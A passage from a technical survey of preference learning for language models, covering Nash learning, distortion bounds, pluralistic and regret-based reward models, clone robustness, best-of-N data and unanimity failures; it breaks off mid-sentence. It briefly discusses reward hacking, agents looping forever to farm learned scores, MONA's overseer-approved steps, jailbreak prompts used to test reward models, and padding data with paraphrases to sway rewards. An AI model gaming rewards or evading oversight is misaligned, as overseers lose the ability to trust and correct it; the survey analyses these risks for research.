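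The target is the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Developers approach this target through self-play, training the policy against opponents built from its earlier versions. They usually add a KL penalty for both players. Since the game is symmetric, no opponent can beat the target policy more than half the time. If the policy is free to choose any response, the target is the maximal lottery described earlier.

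In the example above, 70% of people prefer A to B in direct comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward gives this preference little weight because the pair is rare in the data. A preference model can represent it separately if there are enough comparisons to learn it, so a policy that has to avoid C will choose A.

The proof of the distortion bound is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, two straight lines bound the logistic curve, which gives

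$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar u(y_1) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y_2).$$

If we draw $y_1$ from the Nash policy and $y_2$ from the policy with the highest average utility, the left side averages at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. The right side must then also average at least zero. Rearranging it shows that the highest average utility is at most $D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's average utility.

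Even the best guarantee allows poor results. With only two responses to choose from, Nash learning always picks the one that doesn't mention the Pell Grant, since 58.5% of choices favor it. After dividing the utilities by 10 to fit between 0 and 1, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 on average and leaving it out is worth 0.08. The better response is therefore worth 2.5 times as much as the one Nash learning picks, which is well within the bound of 5 for choices this sharp.

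### Asking each person for more

The impossibility result assumes one comparison per person. Suppose instead that everyone in the three populations chooses between A and B twice, making a fresh judgment each time. In the indifferent population, 50% of people give the same answer twice, compared with 71% in each divided population. This reveals the disagreement but not which response is better, because the two divided populations still give identical results. A third answer distinguishes them. If A is better on average, 31% of people pick A all three times and 26% pick B all three times. If B is better, these shares are reversed. Real annotators may remember their earlier answers, so their repeated judgments may not be fresh.

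Asking about different pairs, as in the coffee example, can be more efficient. Halpern and colleagues report that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of types of people. In another model, asking people to pick the best of three responses has a similar effect. Response times could also help if the few students who need the grant choose it quickly while the others hesitate.

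The training method has to use information about which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods pool the answers without regard to who gave them.

Shirali and colleagues modify DPO to use a second label from the same person. Their method estimates how much people disagree about each pair and corrects the predicted preference probability accordingly:

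$$\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(\Delta_i)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in utility for person $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. If half the population gains 3 from a response and the other half gains nothing, the average gain is 1.5. An ordinary reward model would learn a gap of 0.98, while the corrected formula gives 1.59. At an even split, however, the correction vanishes at $\bar\Delta = 0$, so it can't tell the three populations in the table apart by their averages.

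A different loss recovers the average exactly if one person of every type labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. For example, in the second population in the table, one person gains 3.23 from A and two each lose 1. All three pick A 7.0% of the time and all three pick B 2.0% of the time. The log of the ratio of these frequencies is 1.23, the sum of the three utility differences, and dividing by three gives the average of 0.41. The loss discards the other 91% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the rest of the data and still guarantee finding the right policy. They conclude that developers who want to use all the data have to train separate reward models for different types of people.

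### A distribution of scores for each response

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which needs no record of who made each choice. The reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, meant to capture how much people's valuations vary with the hidden context. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the preference probability is

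$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions and a different dispersion for each response. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't indicate which standard applied. To measure hidden context, they calculated the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the normal version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and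 0.41 respectively.

The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
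|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the mean made the models worse than an ordinary reward model. The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of their distributions, which penalises a response that is good by one standard and terrible by the other. This is a sensible way to avoid harmful answers, but it doesn't estimate average utility. In the grant example, the worst case is −1 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't, so ranking by the worst case would also favour leaving it out. The impossibility result still applies to this method, because equal means fit all three populations in the earlier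 table.

### Different answers for different people

Later researchers have tried harder to use information about who is choosing. If a chatbot knows that a student has a low income, it can mention the grant to her without bothering anyone else. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so they can't simply train a separate policy for each. With one comparison per person and enough people in each group, the method achieves the bound $D(\eta)$ for every group at once, while Nash learning guarantees it only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

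They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. They measured the distortion for six groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. Averaged over many runs, the distortion of the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 with an untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised the average utility of the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

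The simulated people always picked the coffee they had rated higher, so $\eta$ was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The small losses suggest that losses in real populations can be far below the worst case, at least for coffee. The result depends on having only four options, and on groups that the researchers selected partly because their tastes differed from the average.

Other methods learn a reward for each person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, represents a person's reward as a weighted combination of a few components that everyone shares. Developers learn the components once from a large dataset, then estimate only the weights for each new person. Freedman cites a finding that ten comparisons can be enough to do this. A "jury" of these personal reward models then ranks the candidate responses and votes on them under an explicit rule. In tests with simulated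 people whose values came from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, the choice of jury and voting rule made a substantial difference. The vote uses only each juror's ranking, so it again discards how much each person stands to gain or lose. To maximize average utility, a developer would instead add up the personal rewards, which would have to be on the same scale.

### Whose gain counts for how much?

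Choices don't reveal such a common scale. As with a single annotator, the size of each person's rewards depends on how noisy her choices are, so if two people care equally about a response, the one who judges more carefully would have more influence on the average. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by giving everyone the same $\eta$, which in effect assumes that people who choose equally consistently have the same amount at stake.

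Whether the chatbot should mention the grant depends on such an assumption. If a developer rescales everyone's utilities so that the better response is worth 1 and the worse is worth 0, low-income students gain 1 from the information and the others lose 1. The average change is then −0.6, so the chatbot should leave the grant out. Most people would reject that scale because being able to afford college matters more than reading an irrelevant paragraph. That is a moral judgment about the students' lives, and comparisons between responses can't replace it, however many the developer collects.

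Averaging people's utilities is a moral choice. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both responses have the same average, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first higher. With two people, the products are 4 and 3. Shirali and colleagues object that this rule's ranking depends on the free constant in each person's utilities. If we add 10 to both utilities of the person who gets 1 from the second response, the products become 24 and 33, and the second response ranks higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities gives a ranking that doesn't depend on these constants. They favour equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But without a common scale, a developer can't say what equal weights are,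 since doubling a person's weight has the same effect as doubling her utilities.

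## When people compare sequences of actions, is the learned quantity a reward at all?

The contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots compared clips that each showed many actions in a row. A person can judge a clip by what the robot achieved in it, or by how well the robot acted given where it started. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns a different quantity depending on which standard people used.

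### Two ways to judge a clip

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number for that step alone. The return is the sum of the rewards over several steps. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. The advantage of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, minus the value of the state. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, so it measures how far an action falls short of the best one.

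*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips show two steps each, so the agent's total reward is −2 in both, but one clip shows only good moves and the other only bad ones. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, in a state with a value of −5.

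| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Steps still needed afterwards | 3 | 7 |
| Total if the agent then acts perfectly | −5 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made, is that people compare the rewards collected in the clips. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model and propose a regret model instead. For clips $c_1$ and $c_2$, with reward $r$ and advantage $A^*$ at each step, the two models are

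$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c_1} r - \sum_{c_2} r\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c_1} A^* - \sum_{c_2} A^*\Big).$$

In the example, the partial-return model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people choose the clip with the good moves 98% of the time.

The models also differ in how they account for luck. Suppose a risky action has an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10, and a safe action always gives 0. The risky action is better because it gains 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 on average and the safe action would be better. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so we can't tell from her labels which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11,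 and the safe one to both when it is 9. She is in effect choosing between gambles, which annotators of single responses never do.

### How people judged a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the models with people recruited online, who first learned to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost about a dollar, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

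The regret model typically gave a probability of 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). When the researchers held the difference in collected reward fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed relative to where it had started.

The researchers also split the labels into training sets of various sizes and learned a reward from each. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

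This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward in a clip, at least in a game whose rules and payoffs they have just learned. But neither model predicted individual choices well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to simulate human labels, but it relies on the same study, so it adds no independent support.

### An advantage used as a reward

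Both formulas add up a number for every step and apply the logistic function to the difference between the totals. Training finds whatever numbers best predict the choices. If people judge by regret, those numbers are advantages, even if the developer calls them rewards. This is the main point of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). The developer then trains an agent to maximise the sum of these numbers over the future, although each advantage already takes the future into account.

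If the advantages are exact, this does no harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and no action scores more, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0. An agent that always takes the best action gets exactly 0, which makes the value of every state zero under the new reward. The long-run worth of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. An agent that plans ahead therefore makes the same choices as one that simply takes the highest-scoring action at each step, and both act optimally under the original reward. The discount factor makes no difference.

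Advantages can even speed up learning, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step was good. In simulations on 100 grid tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from learned advantages than from the true rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

### Why loops are dangerous

Learned advantages contain errors, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to the score of every step. Such a constant is harmless for single responses, but when the number of steps in a task can vary, it is added more times on a longer route.

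In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If every learned score is 1.5 too high, the scores become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping forward and back then gains 1, so an agent that maximises its total score will repeat this forever and never reach the goal. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still goes straight to the goal, because 1.5 is more than −0.5. If the scores were only 0.5 too high, each round trip would lose 1 and both agents would reach the goal.

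If any loop, meaning a sequence that returns to the state where it began, has a positive total score, an agent that adds up the scores never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always finishes, even in tasks where it would do better to continue. Neither problem arises when the highest score in every state is zero.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, with 10 to 1,000 simulated preferences that followed the regret model. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loops correctly predicted which kind would do better. So treating advantages as rewards was usually harmless, but the researchers couldn't say in advance when a positive loop would appear.

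Subtracting the highest score in each state eliminated the difference between the agents. The researchers advise against this in practice because it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return. They suggest including steps in the training clips from after the task is over, when nothing more happens. These steps have a known reward of zero, which helps fix the constant.

If people do judge by partial return, the labels themselves leave the constant undetermined. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step imply the same preferences between clips of equal length, but the first makes an agent hurry to the goal and the second makes it stay away. Regret-based labels avoid this problem because changing the constant changes which actions are best. Knox and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited regret-based labels always determine the optimal policies if the learning method also assumes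 regret.

### Single responses and conversations

When annotators compare two complete responses to one prompt and the task ends there, the advantage is

$$A^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \max_{y'} r(x,y').$$

The subtracted term only changes the free constant for that prompt, so the two theories predict the same choices. The score can therefore be called either a reward or an advantage.

A reply in a conversation affects what the user writes next, but developers of chat models have typically trained each reply to maximise its own score, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards are meant to be added up over the whole task. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so optimising each turn alone is correct.

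Suppose a user's question has two equally likely meanings. A right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer is worth 0, and having to clarify what she meant is worth −0.1. Answering at once is worth 0.5 on average, while asking what she meant is worth −0.1 in that turn but 0.9 over the conversation. The direct answer is therefore better by 0.6 in immediate reward, but the clarifying question is better by 0.4 in advantage. A model trained one turn at a time learns to ask only if annotators consider the rest of the conversation when they compare responses.

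Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators often don't consider how a conversation will continue, and that those who see only the conversation so far tend to prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning over a clarifying question. In their method, simulated users reply to the clarifying question, and the label depends on whether each user gets the answer she wanted. Across three language models, training on these labels gave scores 4–5% higher than training on labels based on the model's first reply alone, on a measure of how well the answers matched what users wanted. The experiment shows that foresight in the labels is useful, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how much foresight real annotators have. The advantage reading makes sense of how developers train chat models,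 but there is little direct evidence that annotators of text judge this way.

A developer can't easily avoid the question by adding up scores over a whole conversation. Each turn creates a new prompt with its own arbitrary constant. The total would include all these constants, which could reward the model for prolonging the conversation or ending it.

DPO avoids this particular ambiguity. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, study training with a KL penalty at every step. In our notation, the optimal policy then satisfies

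$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = Q^*(x,y) - V^*(x),$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the long-run worth of the response and the value of the prompt, both including the penalty. The left side is the quantity that DPO fits to comparisons, so it is an advantage, and normalisation fixes its constant.

### Which future does the annotator imagine?

The regret model assumes that people judge an action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead consider what they believe the agent can do. For example, someone who believes a driver is clumsy may prefer a longer road to a short one along a cliff, even though the short road is the best route for a perfect driver.

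In one experiment, three groups of 46 people chose between pairs of driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and the third watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

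In a simulated grid with cliffs, agents generally did best when the labels were based on their actual level of skill. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 with such labels and −8.5 with labels based on perfect control. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did best with labels based on perfect control.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also objects that an annotator may not know the best policy. It models her as judging a clip by the reward in it plus what she expects the agent she is watching to achieve afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) warns that an algorithm that treats all behaviour as optimal can attribute the effects of a poor policy to bad luck, and proposes recording which policy produced each clip.

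Kim and colleagues apply a similar idea to text by adding a term to DPO for how far the model that wrote a response departs from the best policy later in the text. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 37% on an instruction-following test, compared with 24% for DPO. However, KTO, which doesn't use regret, reached 35% and did better on some other tests. The training labels came from synthetic data and from checking mathematical answers, so the results are weak evidence about how people judge.

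### Can annotators learn to judge as the algorithm assumes?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people compare clips instead of changing the algorithm to suit people. They kept the game's payoffs the same and displayed each clip's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgments by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage judgments by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

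| Change | Intended basis | People in the group | Did labels fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figure | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in a different game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
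| Train people in a different game | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the figure worked for both models, but it requires knowing the true reward, which would make preference learning unnecessary. Training people is more practical. Training them to judge by partial return made the labels fit the assumed model better but made the learned reward worse, which the researchers attribute to the partial return model's problems with identifying the right reward. Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. The control group in that experiment already followed regret more closely than the group trained on partial return followed partial return.

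Rewording the question is the easiest change to make and had the weakest effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question asked which path people would prefer "to start with". This wording was meant to make them consider expected outcomes, including luck, but it significantly shifted their preferences towards regret instead. The significance tests compared labels, and each group had only 9 or 10 people, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results.

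These results all come from grid games. A similar change for language models would be to ask annotators which reply will lead to the better conversation, but this would work only if they could predict how the conversation will go.

### Agents that take many turns

The same choice arises for language models that search for information or use software over many turns to complete a task. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes applying DPO to pairs of complete attempts, with the total reward of each attempt in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two attempts at the same task start in the same state and run to the end, partial return and regret predict the same preference, apart from luck. But one label for a whole attempt doesn't show which turns were good, and the paper calls this supervision coarse.

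*Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each complete reply as one action and trains a second network to predict the return from each turn onward. The algorithm uses these predictions to calculate an advantage for every turn. A reply's long-term effects are estimated from later rewards, so whoever judges the reply doesn't have to foresee those effects.

*MONA* (2025) takes the opposite approach and has the agent optimise each step alone, with an overseer's approval reflecting how useful the step seems for the rest of the task. This is close to training each turn on an annotator's judgment of its advantage. The agent has no incentive to learn a multi-step plan whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand, which reduces one kind of reward hacking. But a good step gets a low score if the overseer can't see where it leads. A developer who adds up the approval scores over the whole task loses some of the protection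 against reward hacking, because the agent then has a reason to plan for future approval.

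## How do the responses compared and the network's features shape the reward?

Annotators decide only which of two responses wins. Even if every annotator's preferences stay the same, the reward can also depend on which responses are compared, how many versions of each are included, and which features the network uses to tell them apart.

### Adding a third response

In the earlier Borda example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These same preferences produce different rewards depending on which pairs the annotators compare. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and its reward is log 1.5, or 0.41, higher than B's. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces A 58 times as often as B in the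 first case, and B 21 times as often as A in the second.

The order depends on how often C appears. If annotators compare C with A as often as with B, A keeps the higher reward as long as more than half of all comparisons are between A and B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same population with colours as the options. Three of five people prefer blue to red, but adding green puts red first. The paper regards this as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

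It is reasonable to treat C as relevant if someone picked it as a fair standard of comparison. Everyone ranks B above C, while 40% of people rank A below C, which is some evidence about how widely acceptable A and B are. In most preference datasets, though, C is just another text that a language model happened to write.

### Near-duplicates

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the data in the example also contain near-copies of A, and annotators compare every pair equally often. They split evenly between any two versions of A, and they choose each version over any other response as often as they choose A.

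| Versions of A in the data | B's lead over A in reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.07 |

B beats C every time but loses to A 60% of the time. Each extra version of A adds another opponent that B usually loses to, until B falls behind.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a condition for avoiding this problem. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same reward and all other rewards barely change. They prove that standard training with a small penalty on squared scores isn't robust. The table illustrates why, since adding the second version of A cuts B's lead by about two thirds however closely it resembles the first. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore add paraphrases of it to the data, and a language model that generates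 near-duplicate responses could have the same effect by accident.

Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In one of their examples, the space is a square and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a point right next to one of the corners weighted 0.375 gives that corner and the new point a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights hardly change. In the example with A, B and C, if each of the three answers has a total weight of one third, the four versions of A share the weight that one version had, and B's lead returns to 0.31.

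Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust if annotators' rewards change smoothly with the distance between responses. Whether they do depends on how one measures distance. A response that gives the correct dose of a medicine can be worded almost identically to one that gives ten times that dose, and it would be wrong to treat them as copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the choice of representation, distance and space of possible responses. The weighted reward still follows a Borda order, with each opponent counting according to its weight. The developer is in effect choosing a base measure, which is also necessary for reading the reward as a density.

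To see the problem in a trained network, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romantic descriptions had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put descriptions of art first. With the weights, adding the near-copies left the averages about the same. They designed the case to show the effect and draw no conclusion about how often it happens in real datasets.

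Dropping the reward solves only part of the problem. Exact copies of a response don't affect the maximal lottery, which is the target of Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change it, no matter how close the copy is.

### Picking the winner from several samples

Developers often have a language model write $N$ responses to a prompt and ask a judge to pick the best. They then pair the best response with either the worst of the rest or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what reward a model learns from these pairs, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

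They begin with an idealised version in which the loser is a fresh draw from the same language model. Because winner and loser are then independent, the reward is the log of a density ratio, as in the earlier case of winners and losers from separate sources:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)} + C.$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$, $F(y)$ is the probability that it writes a response no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it writes a strictly worse one. The numerator is the probability that $y$ is the best of $N$ draws, since all $N$ must be no better than $y$ but not all can be worse. If each response is rare, the formula simplifies to $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant. If the loser is instead the worst of a separate set of $N$ draws, the reward becomes $(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}$ plus a constant.

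Both rewards rank responses correctly but space them differently. For $N = 4$, the table gives the gaps in reward between responses that are better than 90%, 50% and 10% of what the language model writes.

| Gap in reward | Loser is a random draw | Loser is the worst of four |
|---|---|---|
| Between 90% and 50% | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Between 50% and 10% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

A larger $N$ multiplies every gap by the same factor, so a developer could offset it by raising β. But changing β can't turn one column into the other, so the rule for choosing losers affects the final policy.

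None of these gaps measures how much better one response is than another. The judge makes no errors, so the strength of her preferences can't be inferred from noise in her choices. The conflicting labels that keep the gaps finite arise because a freshly drawn loser is sometimes better than the winner. The gaps also depend on which model wrote the alternatives. If the developer switches to a weaker language model, the two responses that were better than 90% and 50% of outputs might now be better than 99% and 90%. With a random loser, the gap between them would then shrink from 1.8 to 0.3.

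In practice, the loser comes from the same $N$ responses as the winner, so the better response wins every time. No finite gap in scores fits such data exactly, so the size of the learned gaps depends on whatever limits the network's scores. When the scores have a fixed limit, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach those of the idealised versions as $N$ grows. A larger $N$ also widens the margins but leaves fewer comparisons that involve middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful.

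### When annotators choose among more than two responses

Luce's choice rule assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. This assumption is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, though here the term concerns the probability of each choice rather than a group's ranking.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model guessing someone's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they choose "dog" and "cat" half the time each. If "feline" is added as an option, Luce's rule gives each word a third of the choices. Real people would still choose "dog" half the time, and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", which mean the same thing.

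This rarely causes problems when annotators compare pairs, because the formula only has to predict choices between two answers. With longer lists, the less popular kind of answer can get the higher reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, and the list contains two answers of that kind and one of the other. The two popular answers each get 30% of the choices and the unpopular one gets 40%, so the unpopular answer's reward is higher by log(4/3).

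Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. A simulated annotator, also GPT-4, chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each of 800 training queries contained one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50% because the three GPT-4 answers split the choices for informative answers. Each received about 23% of all choices, against 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

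They suggest converting such choices into pairs, though they warn that this may also be flawed. It is flawed if the annotator names only her favourite. When she picks the short GPT-3.5 answer, it beats three informative GPT-4 answers, but when she picks a GPT-4 answer, only one of its three wins is against GPT-3.5. On average, the GPT-3.5 answer then wins 0.9 comparisons between the two models per query, and the GPT-4 answers win 0.7. If she ranks all four answers, the GPT-4 answers win 70% of the comparisons between the two models, as they should. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings into pairs, but Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of four continuations.

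If the reward is the policy's own log-probability, as in the density reading, even comparing responses in pairs doesn't prevent a less popular answer with many paraphrases from taking most of the probability, as in the earlier example. A long answer can usually be reworded in more ways than a short one, so Xu and colleagues expect this kind of training to favour ideas that take longer to express.

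### A unanimous preference, reversed

The analysis so far assumes that each response's score can be adjusted independently. In practice, most responses appear in only one comparison, so a response's score comes almost entirely from features it shares with other responses.

A reward model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in a reward model whose final layer is trained while the rest stays frozen.

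The following case simplifies their counterexample. Two thirds of annotators value detail and clarity equally. The others want as little detail as possible and don't care about clarity. Annotators always pick the response they prefer and compare all pairs equally often.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Utility to the majority | Utility to the minority | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.050 |
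| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.553 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.549 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B′ is a slightly shorter and clearer version of B, and everyone prefers it to B. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.50 for detail and 0.06 for clarity, so B′ gets the lower reward. In every other pair, the preferred response wins two thirds of the time, and detail alone predicts this fairly well by spacing A, B and C evenly. More weight on clarity would put B′ ahead of B, but it would improve the prediction for that pair only slightly, because the two responses are so similar, and it would worsen the predictions for other pairs. If each response had its own freely fitted score, B′ would score higher than B.

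Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the separation between rewards to a budget. It is limited because the loss penalises wide gaps when annotators disagree. Most of it goes to distinctions that are common in the data or involve large differences in features.

Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for linear rewards based only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can also fail to rank one response above another when everyone prefers it. They propose a rule that imposes every unanimous preference as a constraint, then ranks responses by majority wins as far as the features allow.

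Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still fail to respect unanimity. This can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their weights. Their counterexamples use more responses for more flexible models, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also find that changing the data can prevent the failure. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses are all the same length and spread evenly across all directions.

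These theorems show that reversals can happen, but not that they are common or large. In the table, B leads B′ by only 0.004, which would barely affect a policy. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reversal would then give a response that is better on all three a lower reward than the worse response.

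### Coarse features hide disagreement

If coarse features cause errors, richer ones seem the obvious solution. Dong and colleagues show that richer features can also expose disagreements that no single score can represent. Let $\bar p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same to the network. The loss beyond that of a perfect forecaster then splits exactly into two parts:

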